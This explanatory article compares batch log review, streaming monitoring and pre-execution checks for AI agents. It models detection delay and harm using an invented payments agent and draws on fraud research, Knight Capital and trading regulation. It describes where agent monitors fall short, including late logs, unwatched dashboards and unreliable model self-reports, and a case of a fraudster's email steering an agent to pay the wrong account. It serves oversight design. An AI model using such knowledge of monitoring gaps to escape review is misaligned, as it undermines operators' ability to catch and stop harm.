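# Batch Review and Streaming Oversight of AI Agents: Detection Delay, Harmed Actions and Response Time

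## What do batch review and streaming oversight mean for an AI agent?

Batch review and streaming oversight are two ways of supervising an AI agent, a language model connected to tools that let it act on other systems as well as write text. In batch review, people or programs analyse the agent's stored logs at intervals, such as every hour or every night, or on demand after a complaint. In streaming oversight, a program analyses each record as it arrives and can raise an alert and stop the agent while it is still working. Both apply to actions that have already taken effect, whereas a pre-execution check is one that an action must pass before it can run.

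When language models mostly answered questions, slow review did little harm because a person decided whether to act on each answer. Agents now often act without a person making that decision. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that between November 2024 and February 2026, "action" tools, which directly edit files, run code or execute financial transactions, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use.

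### One action and its record

Suppose a company gives an agent the goal "pay this week's approved supplier invoices". The model breaks the goal into steps. For each step that needs another system, it writes a request that names a tool and gives the values to pass to it. Ordinary software around the model runs the tool (here, a function that submits a bank transfer) and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next step. Each run of a tool is an *action*. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for agent logs, also uses a financial transaction as one of its introductory examples.

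According to Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, users delegate discretion to an agent as well as tasks, since the agent decides how to reach the goal. A payment can therefore be wrong even though every component worked. For example, if the agent submits a well-formed transfer to the wrong account, the bank accepts it and the log shows a success.

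An *event* is the time-stamped record of one action or one change of state, such as the grant of a new permission. A full event for one payment could look like this, with invented values:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Request | "Pay this week's approved supplier invoices" |
| Identity | Payables agent, version 1.4, conversation 8812 |
| Time | 09:12:04, duration 0.6 seconds |
| Tool call | Submit transfer, call number 31 |
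| Arguments | £4,800, account ending 7730 |
| Result | Accepted by the bank |
| Model's reasoning, where available | "Invoice matches the order; supplier changed its bank details on Monday" |

Many real logs hold less. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the companion draft that covers tool calls, recommends recording the tool's name and the call's identifier, but makes the arguments and the result opt-in because they may contain sensitive information. By default, the draft also leaves out the model's instructions, inputs and outputs, which are often large and sensitive. These defaults are reasonable for privacy, but they make wrong payments hard to catch. Without the arguments, a reviewer can see that the agent made a transfer, but not to whom or for how much.

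Products differ in how consistently they record what an agent does. The dashboard described in OpenAI's *Tracing* documentation shows each step's recorded inputs, outputs, duration and status, and tracing is on by default for new sessions. But the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, civil-society groups and universities, found in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that current agent frameworks do not consistently generate the records companies need for monitoring.

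The last row of the table needs some caution. Srikumar and Nguyen note that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* calls for monitoring a model's reasoning, since an unsafe plan may show up there before the agent acts on it. But Passi and Singh warn that a model's account of its own steps is often inaccurate or incomplete in ways that are hard to notice. A reviewer can reasonably use the reasoning to spot possible problems, then check the arguments for evidence.

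### From the wrong payment to the stopped agent

Suppose the payment above is wrong because a fraudster emailed the company "new bank details" for a supplier and the agent accepted them. At 09:12 the agent pays the first invoice into the fraudster's account, then continues through that supplier's other invoices. This is an *in-progress incident*, an ongoing run of harmful actions that somebody could still cut short. The company reviews its logs every hour, on the hour. The times are invented, but each interval exists in some form in any system where a person reviews logs and then stops the agent.

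| Interval | What happens | Clock | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log delivery | The event travels from the agent's software to the log store | 09:12–09:30 | 18 |
| Waiting | The event sits there until the next review | 09:30–10:00 | 30 |
| Analysis | The review runs, finds the changed account and raises an alert | 10:00–10:05 | 5 |
| Triage | A person judges whether the alert is real and what to do | 10:05–10:30 | 25 |
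| Revocation | Staff withdraw the agent's credentials and the bank starts refusing them | 10:30–10:40 | 10 |

Some logs arrive only after an agent finishes its run, a delay that is easy to overlook. Splunk's *handler*, a documentation page, describes a component that logs the activity of OpenAI-based agents. The component collects the steps of a run as they happen but sends them to Splunk's service only when the whole trace is complete. The record of a payment made in the first minute of a twenty-minute run would then reach the log store about nineteen minutes late, and faster analysis could not shorten that delay.

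Five minutes for analysis is optimistic, because it assumes the company already has a program that compares payee accounts with known ones. A person reading the log would need longer. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer it, producing a raw log of 7,230 words, which would take perhaps half an hour to read. Finding the fault in a log is also hard. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) cites earlier work on tracing failures after the fact, which identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the responsible step only 14.2% of the time.

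*Triage* is slow for a different reason. It requires someone who knows the business. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients. When the monitor flags a possible compliance violation, a reviewer has to work out whether the agent made a defensible judgement or a discriminatory one, which takes more than skill in handling alerts. In the payment example, someone has to phone the supplier.

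*Revocation* is the withdrawal of the credentials or permissions the agent needs to act. It is complete when the agent can no longer make payments, which may be some time after an administrator starts it.

Three sums follow from these intervals:

- **Detection delay** is the time from the first harmful action to the alert: log delivery + waiting + analysis = 18 + 30 + 5 = 53 minutes.
- **Response time** is the time from the alert until the agent can no longer act: triage + revocation = 25 + 10 = 35 minutes.
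- **Exposure time** is detection delay + response time = 53 + 35 = 88 minutes.

The amount of money misdirected in 88 minutes depends on how fast the agent pays. The split between detection delay and response time also matters, because shortening one leaves the other unchanged. Suppose the company switches to streaming oversight, so that each event arrives within two seconds and a program checks it within one more. Detection delay drops from 53 minutes to three seconds. If the same person still calls the supplier and the same administrator still withdraws the credentials by hand, exposure time is about 35 minutes, and a faster alert can't bring it below that. If the company instead keeps the hourly review and makes revocation automatic and instant, the agent keeps paying for 53 minutes.

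An incident can also end on its own before a review finds it. If the supplier had been owed for only six invoices, the agent might have paid them all by 09:25. The ten o'clock review would still find the fraud, and the company could still ask its bank to recall the money, but it would be too late to stop any of the payments.

### Three arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | When it looks | What it can still prevent | What it costs the agent in speed |
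|---|---|---|---|
| Batch review | At the next scheduled review, or on demand | The rest of a long incident, and the next incident of the same kind | Nothing |
| Streaming oversight | Seconds after each action, if log delivery is fast | Later actions in the same incident | Almost nothing, since the agent does not wait |
| Pre-execution check | Before each action that it covers | The first harmful action, if the check recognises it | A pause at every check: short for an automatic rule, long for a person's approval |

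Batch review lets the reviewer see the finished job whole, an advantage that the payment example doesn't show. Passi and Singh watched a computational biology laboratory test agents on the analysis of fruit-fly movement. One agent produced a tidy output file whose values fell within the permitted tolerance. The team had to go back over its steps to find that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly's speed happened to be close to the average. A reviewer watching each action as it happened might not have found any of them alarming.

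Streaming oversight doesn't slow the agent, because the monitor works on a copy of the events. Prefactor's *Observe for OpenAI Agents SDK agents* says that recording stays off the agent's critical path, and that only the optional guardrails act inline, where they can hold a risky action for human approval. This is a vendor's sales page, but the design it describes is plausible. The monitoring does require extra computing. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's real-time classifiers, which screen a model's outputs for policy violations, at first added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic later cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and the expensive analysis only on the small share that the light check flags.

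A pre-execution check makes the agent wait, and it is the only one of the three arrangements that could have caught the 09:12 payment before it went out. *PreFlect* (2026) argues that most existing methods have an agent reflect on its errors only after it has acted, when those errors may already have caused harm or become irreversible. It proposes that the agent criticise and revise its plan before carrying it out. A company could go further and have a person approve every action, but Passi and Singh observe that the agent then loses much of its practical value. A company would more likely require approval for a few kinds of action and let the rest run under the monitor.

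(Usage varies here. Passi and Singh count approval points as part of "real-time monitoring". Keeping them apart is useful when the question is delay, because an approval point holds the action back and a monitor does not.)

### Why a live dashboard is not enough

Streaming oversight needs a rule that raises alerts, because detection delay runs until the alert. A screen that refreshes every second has a very short log delivery time and no scheduled wait, but without such a rule it never raises an alert. If nobody is looking at the screen at 09:12, the event appears promptly, scrolls off, and waits for a person to come back, just as it would have waited for the hourly review.

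Having a person watch an agent live helps less than it might seem. Passi and Singh argue that live monitoring overloads the viewer with as much information as reading logs afterwards, and adds a time limit because the viewer must interpret the steps while the agent is taking new ones. A scrolling list of tool calls is easy to build but does little to show that the agent has just accepted false information. Passi and Singh also argue that a pause button is no use to someone who cannot tell when to press it.

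*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* says, "Detection is only worth its cost if something acts on it." *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists possible interventions, from a warning or a pause to a rollback or a shutdown. It treats the choice among them as an open research question, and suggests that adaptive thresholds could do better than fixed ones by accounting for how critical the task is, how reversible the actions are and how much risk has built up in the session.

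### Which agents need real-time detection

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in September 2025, also links noticing to acting. It defines real-time failure detection as the use of automated systems that track an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flag anomalies, and "either halt execution or escalate to human oversight". A dashboard alone does not meet this definition, because it neither halts the agent nor alerts a person. The term is somewhat wider than streaming oversight, since the report recommends layered controls before an action, during execution and across several steps. Its thirteen authors include staff of OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub, so it partly reflects the view of companies that build agents.

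The report does not ask for the same monitoring everywhere. It concentrates on agents that act autonomously over multiple steps, where new errors can compound those of the underlying model, and it names three factors that raise the need for detection:

- **Stakes**, meaning how serious a failure could be. An agent with access to personal and financial data, or one that can alter critical code, ranks high. One that schedules meetings or summarises text ranks low.
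- **Reversibility**, meaning how easily someone can undo the action. The report classes financial transactions, deleted or overwritten data and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a sealed test environment as reversible.
- **Affordances**, meaning what the agent's design and access allow it to do. An agent that picks and chains its own tools and keeps its memory between sessions can fail in subtler ways than one with a fixed set of tools and a fixed workflow.

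The payables agent scores high on the first two, and on the third as well if it chooses its own tools. (Calling all financial transactions irreversible is a simplification, since banks do sometimes recover a transfer, but it is a prudent one.)

Reversibility is harder to use as a guide than the list suggests. If an action can't be undone, detecting it three seconds later doesn't help, so irreversibility is a reason to check the action before it executes. Real-time detection can only protect later payments, so it helps most when an agent makes many small payments in a row and very little when it makes a single large transfer a month.

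According to the report, monitoring can also cost about as much as running the agents, and a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm its operators with alerts or miss a critical failure. Srikumar, who leads AI safety work at the Partnership on AI and co-wrote the report, and Nguyen therefore argue for tiered monitoring, with more for an agent that runs compliance checks on loan applications than for one that summarises meeting notes. They write that companies currently choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets rather than risk.

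## How does a delay in detection turn into harmed actions?

Matching the amount of monitoring to the risk, as Srikumar and Nguyen propose, requires some estimate of what a delay costs. The simplest estimate multiplies three numbers:

**harmed actions = actions per minute × harmful share × exposure time**

The harmful share is the fraction of the agent's actions that go wrong while the fault lasts. If an agent takes 20 actions a minute and half of them are harmful, ten minutes of exposure produces 100 harmed actions. Multiplying that number by the average loss per harmed action gives the total financial loss. This calculation holds if the agent's pace and the harmful share stay constant. Those conditions fit a wrong setting reasonably well, but they are a poor fit for a fault that spreads or a single catastrophic command.

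Under batch review, exposure time depends partly on luck. Suppose that reviews start every T minutes and that a fault is equally likely to begin at any moment between two of them. A fault that begins just before a review waits almost no time, one that begins just after a review waits nearly T, and the average wait is T/2. The processing time P (log delivery plus analysis) and the response time R come on top:

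- Mean exposure = T/2 + P + R
- Worst exposure = T + P + R

Both formulas assume that the first review detects the fault. If each review had only a 50% chance of detecting it, the company would need one extra review on average, and mean exposure would grow by T.

### A payment agent under four arrangements

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A payables agent makes 20 payments a minute, and a fault makes 25% of them wrong, or 5 a minute. After an alert, a person takes 30 minutes to judge it and another 5 to stop the agent by hand. The daily review needs 60 minutes of processing and the hourly review needs 5. The streaming monitor raises its alert one minute after the first wrong payment. In the last row, a program stops the agent 30 seconds after that alert, without waiting for a person.

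| Arrangement | Mean wait (min) | Processing (min) | Triage (min) | Stop (min) | Mean exposure (min) | Wrong payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily review, human response | 720 | 60 | 30 | 5 | 815 | 4,075 |
| Hourly review, human response | 30 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 70 | 350 |
| Streaming alert, human response | 0 | 1 | 30 | 5 | 36 | 180 |
| Streaming alert, automatic stop | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | about 8 |

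Replacing the daily review with an hourly one spares the most payments, 3,725, and requires no streaming. With the one-minute alert, the human response (triage and the manual stop) takes up 35 of the 36 minutes. Cutting the alert from one minute to one second would spare about 5 payments, while taking ten minutes off triage would spare 50.

A company could also keep its hourly review and automate only the stop. Mean exposure would then be 35.5 minutes, for about 178 wrong payments, which is practically the same result as the streaming alert with the human response. (An automatic stop skips triage, so it will sometimes halt an agent that is working properly. The table puts no price on that.)

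In some settings, though, detection takes much longer than response. IBM's annual study of data breaches, as summarised in SecureWorld's article *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, found that the average breach takes 183 days to identify and 64 to contain, or 247 days in total. Detection takes about three quarters of that time, so it has the most room for improvement.

### Catching an incident while it is still running

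The table assumes that the fault continues until somebody stops it. Many incidents end sooner, for example because the agent finishes its list of invoices. Let an incident last L minutes. The next review begins at a random moment up to T minutes after the incident starts, and it reports P minutes later. The report arrives during the incident only if the review began within the first L − P minutes, so:

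**chance of a report during the incident = (L − P) / T, held between 0 and 1**

The hourly review has a two-thirds chance, (45 − 5)/60, of reporting a 45-minute incident before it ends. The daily review has no chance, since its processing alone takes longer than the incident. An incident would have to last 13 hours for the daily review to have an even chance of reporting it before it ends.

A report during the incident prevents wrong payments only if the response also finishes before the incident ends. The chance of that is (L − P − R)/T, where R is the response time. With hourly review and the 35-minute human response, the chance of a report during the incident is two thirds, but the chance of a stop in time is only one twelfth. The next table gives the average number of wrong payments that each arrangement would prevent, out of the 225 that a 45-minute incident would otherwise produce.

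| Arrangement | Chance of a report in time | Chance of a stop in time | Payments prevented, of 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily review, human response | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hourly review, human response | 67% | 8% | about 1 |
| Hourly review, automatic stop | 67% | 66% | about 65 |
| Streaming alert, human response | 100% | 100% | 45 |
| Streaming alert, automatic stop | 100% | 100% | about 218 |

Hourly review with a human response prevents almost no harm, although its figure in the first column looks respectable. It stops the incident in time only when the incident begins less than five minutes before a review, and even then it prevents at most 25 payments. For an incident of this length, improving only detection or only response leaves most of the harm in place.

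### Testing the relation on real losses

The closest measurement of batch delay comes from *Spade* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which used transaction data from Grab, a large payments and delivery company in Southeast Asia. The detector treats customers and shops as points and transactions as links, and looks for unusually dense clusters, which are a sign of fraud. One full run over about 6 million points and 25 million links took 28 seconds, so the detector could run every 30 seconds.

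In one case, a customer and a merchant colluded in fictitious purchases to collect promotional bonuses. The customer turned fraudulent one second after a detection run had started. That run used an earlier snapshot, so the detector found the customer only after the next run, about a minute after the first one began. By then there had been 720 potentially fraudulent transactions, or about 12 a second. The worst-case formula gives a similar delay of 58 seconds, from a 30-second interval plus 28 seconds of processing. An incremental version of the detector, which updates its result with each transaction, found the same customer with negligible delay.

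Jiang and colleagues also tried grouping transactions into batches for the incremental version. Queueing then accounted for 99.99% of the latency, so a faster computer would hardly have reduced it. They also measured a "prevention ratio", the share of a fraudster's suspicious transactions that come after identification. It fell as latency rose and reached 88.34% for one version that processed suspicious transactions immediately. This figure is an upper limit because it counts every transaction after identification as prevented, while moderators at Grab take some time to ban or freeze the accounts.

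*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), allows a test over much longer periods. It covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their employers. If losses grow linearly, the loss per month should be about the same for short and long frauds. The last column below divides each median loss by the midpoint of its time band.

| Months until detection | Median loss | Approximate loss per month |
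|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | $40,000 | $13,300 |
| 7–12 | $100,000 | $10,500 |
| 13–18 | $150,000 | $9,700 |
| 19–24 | $168,000 | $7,800 |
| 25–36 | $250,000 | $8,200 |
| 37–48 | $429,000 | $10,100 |
| 49–60 | $800,000 | $14,700 |

The monthly figure stays within a factor of two while the duration grows about eighteenfold, which is a good fit for such a crude formula. ACFE's own estimate is a median of $9,400 a month, which it interprets as the additional loss for each month a fraud goes undetected.

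That interpretation is a bit too strong, because the figures compare different frauds and don't show what the same fraud would have cost if it had ended sooner. Seniority could also explain part of the pattern, since frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months and cost $20,700 a month, against 8 months and $6,300 for ordinary employees. The monthly loss also depends heavily on the scheme, at $41,700 for falsified financial statements, $6,400 for false billing and $1,900 for expense claims. A company applying the formula to an agent should therefore estimate a separate rate of loss for each kind of action the agent can take.

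Evidence on response time is more mixed. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) studies emergency stops in blockchain finance, where programs hold and move the money and attackers can drain it within minutes. Its model has the same linear term, containment time × damage rate, plus a one-off cost for the disruption a stop causes and a standing cost for giving somebody the power to stop the system. In 52 incidents with verified timing, a fixed group of keyholders took a median of about 30 minutes to contain the attack, a council took 60–90 minutes, and a community vote took days to weeks.

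Elem and Talmon see support for their model in these incidents, but the comparison between groups fits it poorly. The keyholders were the fastest, yet their average containment success was 38.0%, against 54.4% for the slower councils. The groups probably faced different attacks. There were only nine council cases, and some attacks finish within a single transaction, before anyone can respond. Losses are also very uneven, with fewer than 50 incidents accounting for about 80% of the total. When damage rates vary this much, the effect of responding half an hour sooner is hard to detect.

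Their measurements also start at the first credible alert, so they leave out detection delay. An earlier analysis of attacks on blockchain finance, *SoK* (2022), measured from the incident itself and found much slower pauses. Of 87 victims that had an emergency pause, 51 used it within 48 hours and only one within the first hour. The two samples cover different incidents, so the gap between them cannot be attributed to detection delay alone, but it suggests that responding within 30 minutes of an alert does not guarantee that exposure lasts only 30 minutes.

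### When the harm runs out or slows down

An agent can't pay out more money than the account holds. Long before an account is empty, a spending limit may slow the losses. Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand (2026), in *Lessons Not Learned*, put both facts into one formula for bridges, the systems that move tokens between blockchains:

**loss ≤ min(V, C₀ + rΔ)**

V is the total value at risk, C₀ is the amount that can leave at once, r is the rate at which that allowance refills, and Δ is the time needed to detect the attack and stop it. If the allowance is $1 million and refills at $1 million a day, stopping the attack after one hour limits the loss to about $1.04 million, and stopping it after a day limits the loss to $2 million. The delay is 24 times longer, but the maximum loss less than doubles because up to $1 million can leave immediately in either case.

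Ahmadvand and colleagues replayed past bridge hacks, which caused $3.52 billion in losses, in a model with these limits and their other proposed controls. Modelled losses fell 105-fold with a one-hour stop and 59-fold with a one-day stop. The model assumes that the controls work and that the attacker cannot remove them. This means a limit on the payables agent's payments per hour can prevent more harm than a faster alert, particularly where the response is slow and likely to stay slow. Without such a limit, the bound rises to everything the agent can reach.

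Harm can also be concentrated soon after the first harmful action. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that a real fraud-detection system blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% within a day. Fraudsters often made up to four more transactions very soon after the first, which fits the experts' view that they try to use a card quickly. If most of the harm comes in the first few minutes, cutting the delay from a day to an hour may prevent much less harm than the linear formula predicts, and most of the benefit would come from cutting the delay to less than those few minutes.

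### When the harm grows

Suppose that the payables agent writes a fraudster's bank details into a supplier file that other agents also use. More agents then make wrong payments as time passes. If the harmful rate starts at 5 a minute and doubles every 10 minutes, the total after an exposure of E minutes is the area under that rising curve:

**harmed actions = 5 × (10 / ln 2) × (2^(E/10) − 1)**

When the rate is growing, the fault causes about 9,160 wrong payments in 70 minutes, compared with 350 at a constant rate. In 36 minutes it causes about 800, compared with 180. Moving from the hourly review to the streaming alert therefore removes about 91% of the harm when the rate is growing and about half when it is constant. At 1.5 minutes the total is still about 8, because the fault has had little time to spread.

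The hourly review's exposure varies from 40 to 100 minutes, depending on when the fault begins, with a mean of 70 minutes. At a constant rate, the average harm equals the harm from a 70-minute exposure. With doubling, the mean exposure understates the average harm, because the last half hour of a 100-minute exposure does far more damage than the first. Averaged over all starting times, the hourly review lets through about 17,400 wrong payments, nearly twice the number for a 70-minute exposure.

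Doubling cannot continue for long. At the daily review's mean exposure of 815 minutes, the formula gives a number with 27 digits, which is obviously nonsense. Researchers who study computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, use an equation with a built-in ceiling. *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016) gives the standard form:

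**di/dt = β × i × (1 − i)**

Here i is the infected share of the vulnerable machines and β is the rate at which an infected machine finds new ones. The worm grows almost exponentially while i is small, then slows as fewer healthy machines remain. The time to reach any given share is inversely proportional to the worm's scanning rate, so halving that rate doubles the time defenders have.

That time can be short even in a very large network. According to *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, a well-designed worm reaches a large fraction of N machines in a time proportional to the logarithm of N. For a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and an infection rate β of 1.8 an hour, the estimate (ln N)/β is about seven hours. A network a hundred times larger would add only about two and a half hours. A nightly review would often happen after that time had passed.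 Whether faults spread this way between AI agents depends on what the agents share. Faults may not spread at all among agents with separate files and credentials.

### When one action does all the damage

If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, the number of harmed actions is one whether the alert comes a second or a day later. For this reason, *StepSafe* (2026), an evaluation of agent monitors, counts an attack as stopped only if the monitor intervenes at or before the harmful step.

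Bridge attackers often change an owner or a set of signers shortly before taking the money, and a monitor can raise an alert on that change. But Ahmadvand and colleagues found that in 4 of the 7 hacks with known timing, the theft followed within an hour of the change, and at DIMO, one of the hacked projects, it followed 24 seconds after a malicious upgrade. They conclude that "an alert alone comes too late" and propose a compulsory delay before such changes take effect, to give people time to act on the alert before any harm occurs. In their model, a 48-hour delay combined with an emergency stop cancelled the malicious change in 6 of the replayed hacks.

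Whether a faster alert helps with a single reversible action depends on the deadline for reversing it. Suppose the company can recall a payment for 60 minutes after making it (the real period depends on the payment system). If the recall is immediate, an alert after 59 minutes is as useful as one after 1 minute, but an alert after 61 minutes is too late to recover the payment.

A run of reversible payments lies in between. If staff recall every wrong payment as soon as they stop the agent, the company permanently loses only those made more than 60 minutes earlier. That is 5 × (E − 60) payments when the exposure, E, is longer than the 60-minute deadline. At 815 minutes of exposure, 3,775 of the 4,075 wrong payments are beyond recall. At 70 minutes, 50 of the 350 are beyond recall, and at 36 minutes the company can recover all 180. With a ten-minute deadline, the same 36-minute exposure would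 leave 130 payments beyond recall, and only the automatic stop would be early enough for staff to recover every payment.

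## What have trading and payments learned about supervising fast automated actions?

Software was trading on stock exchanges thousands of times a second long before language models had access to bank accounts. The best-documented failure of such software happened at Knight Capital, an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs made unintended trades for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The program was conventional software with no AI in it, but the failure is relevant to AI agents because Knight's staff could see the positions growing almost from the start and still took most of an hour to stop the trading.

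### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm, describes an incomplete update to Knight's order router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. On 27 July, Knight began installing the new code in stages on eight servers. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked the work.

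The new code reused a flag, an on/off marker attached to an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. The flag started the new code on seven servers, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter was no longer there to stop it.

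The first signs of the fault were 97 emails that an internal system sent to a group of Knight's staff, starting at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened. The emails named the router and described an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to find the fault afterwards.

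Once the market opened, the faulty code turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and 4 million executed trades, or about 89,000 a minute. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume.

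### Where the 45 minutes went

Detection delay runs until the alert, but strictly speaking Knight never had one, because its main risk screen relied on people watching it and raised no automatic alerts. The nearest equivalent came at the market's opening, when senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in one of the firm's accounts. If that counts as detection, the delay was close to zero and nearly all of the 45 minutes was response time.

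That may be too generous, since staff could see a large position without knowing it was an error. The screen did not show the account's limit, so the viewer had to know it, and under heavy load the figures were late and inaccurate. The SEC found that these weaknesses contributed to Knight's failure to grasp quickly how severe the problem was. It does not say when staff realized this, so the time can't be divided exactly between recognition and response. But even if recognition took 15 minutes, two thirds of the exposure was still response time.

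The response was slow at both stages. Triage was hard because the account held positions from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Stopping the router was hard because Knight had no incident procedures and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made matters worse because Power Peg was still on those servers and new customer orders began to activate it there too. The harmed actions formula with a constant rate does not account for the possibility that a hurried response raises the rate of harm.

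Staff could have disconnected the router without first diagnosing the fault. Doing so would have disrupted normal business, since the router usually handled 1% or more of US share trading. That is a good reason to decide in advance who may disconnect it and on what evidence.

A hard limit would have been faster still. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so they would have passed the limit in under a second. A limit that tight might also have blocked ordinary business, given how many kinds of position the account held. The SEC mentions another simple control that Knight lacked, a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That check would have needed little tuning, because 212 orders went in and millions came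 out.

Knight's slow reviews had also failed. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added safeguards to that system but did not check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. In its periodic compliance reviews, it never considered that the router might malfunction. A periodic review could not have stopped the trading on 1 August, but reviewers had had more than a year to find the missing limit.

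### The American rule sets limits but no alert time

Knight was already subject to a rule about this kind of failure. The Market Access Rule, number 15c3-5, dates from November 2010 and covers brokers with direct access to an exchange. Its text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), combines controls that work at very different speeds:

- Before an order enters the market, the broker's systems must reject it if it would exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders outside price or size limits and orders that look like duplicates.
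- After a trade, surveillance staff must receive an "immediate" report of it.
- At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify them.

The rule doesn't specify how many seconds the report may take or set a deadline for acting on it. It relies mainly on pre-execution checks, which makes sense for a broker because an exchange can execute an order faster than anybody can respond to an alert. The checks must also cover more than one order at a time. Knight's individual orders could have passed a size check, but their total and their repetition revealed the problem. For an agent that makes payments, the equivalent would be a cap on the total sent per hour and a check for duplicate payments, in addition to a maximum for each payment.

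Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was much smaller than the trading loss, so other brokers probably learned more from the loss.

### The European rule sets two speeds

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, is more specific about time (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016*, 2016).

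| Control | When it must work | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade controls (Article 15) | Before the order enters the market | Blocking orders with extreme prices, values or volumes, and floods of messages |
| Real-time monitoring (Article 16) | Alert within five seconds of the relevant event | Spotting disorderly trading |
| Kill functionality (Article 12) | Immediately, in an emergency | Cancelling any or all orders not yet executed, on every exchange |
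| Market-abuse surveillance (Article 13) | Alert at the start of the next trading day, or at its end where people do part of the work | Spotting possible manipulation |
| Self-assessment (Article 9) | Once a year | Checking whether systems and controls are adequate |

The five-second limit covers only the alert. Remedial action must follow "as soon as possible", and the regulation's preamble qualifies this by allowing for a reasonable level of efficiency and expense. A firm could therefore meet the alert deadline and still take half an hour to respond.

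The five seconds also start at "the relevant event", which need not be the first harmful action. If a firm sets its monitor to alert on the thousandth duplicate order, the natural reading is that the five seconds start at that order. Even if they started at the first harmful action, an alert five seconds later would have come after about 7,400 trades at Knight's average pace.

For a failure like Knight's, Article 15's limit on repeated executions matters more than the alert. After a trading strategy has run a set number of times, the system must switch itself off and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. This removes triage from the response time, because people make their judgement after trading has stopped, when a delay only loses business.

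The kill functionality cancels orders still waiting at an exchange, but it does not reverse completed trades, which were the source of Knight's loss. A firm must also stop the program from sending new orders, and the regulation separately requires arrangements for shutting down an algorithm. Article 12 does address Knight's trouble with triage by requiring firms to be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

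Market-abuse surveillance can wait until the next day because it looks for patterns across many orders and trades. In spoofing, for example, a trader places large buy orders that he intends to cancel, so that the price rises before he sells. Each order looks legitimate by itself but suspicious when seen together with the cancellations and the sale, which may take place in another market. Article 13 therefore requires firms to have surveillance systems that can replay the day's data, and staff who check each suspicion against the firm's other trading. The European Commission also wanted the systems' alerts calibrated to keep both false alarms and missed cases low.

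The harm from delay and from false alarms also differs. A runaway program adds to losses every second, and a simple count can reveal the fault. Suspected manipulation leads to an investigation and perhaps a report to the authorities, so a false alarm can put an innocent trader under suspicion. The regulation allows alerts to come the next day in return for better evidence, even though a manipulative algorithm may run all day before anyone notices.

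The same division would suit an agent. A jump in the number of payments needs an alert in seconds, but a monitor that checks one payment at a time may never detect that the agent has been favouring one supplier over several weeks.

The UK kept these deadlines after leaving the EU. They appear in *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), part of the rulebook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British financial regulator. The trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk function must both monitor it in real time. Under the FCA's *Article 12 General monitoring obligations*, exchanges must also issue alerts within five seconds, so a second organisation is watching the same orders. Most companies that run agents have no second observer, although a bank could act as one for payments.

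### How much of this already covers AI agents that trade

A firm cannot avoid the European rules by calling its algorithm an agent. In February 2026, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, published a non-binding briefing that indicates what supervisors expect of algorithmic trading (ESMA, 2026). According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if a computer determines any single parameter of the order, even if a person intervenes before it goes out. An agent that chooses the price or quantity of an order sent to an EU exchange would seem to fall under that definition, and therefore under the five-second alert.

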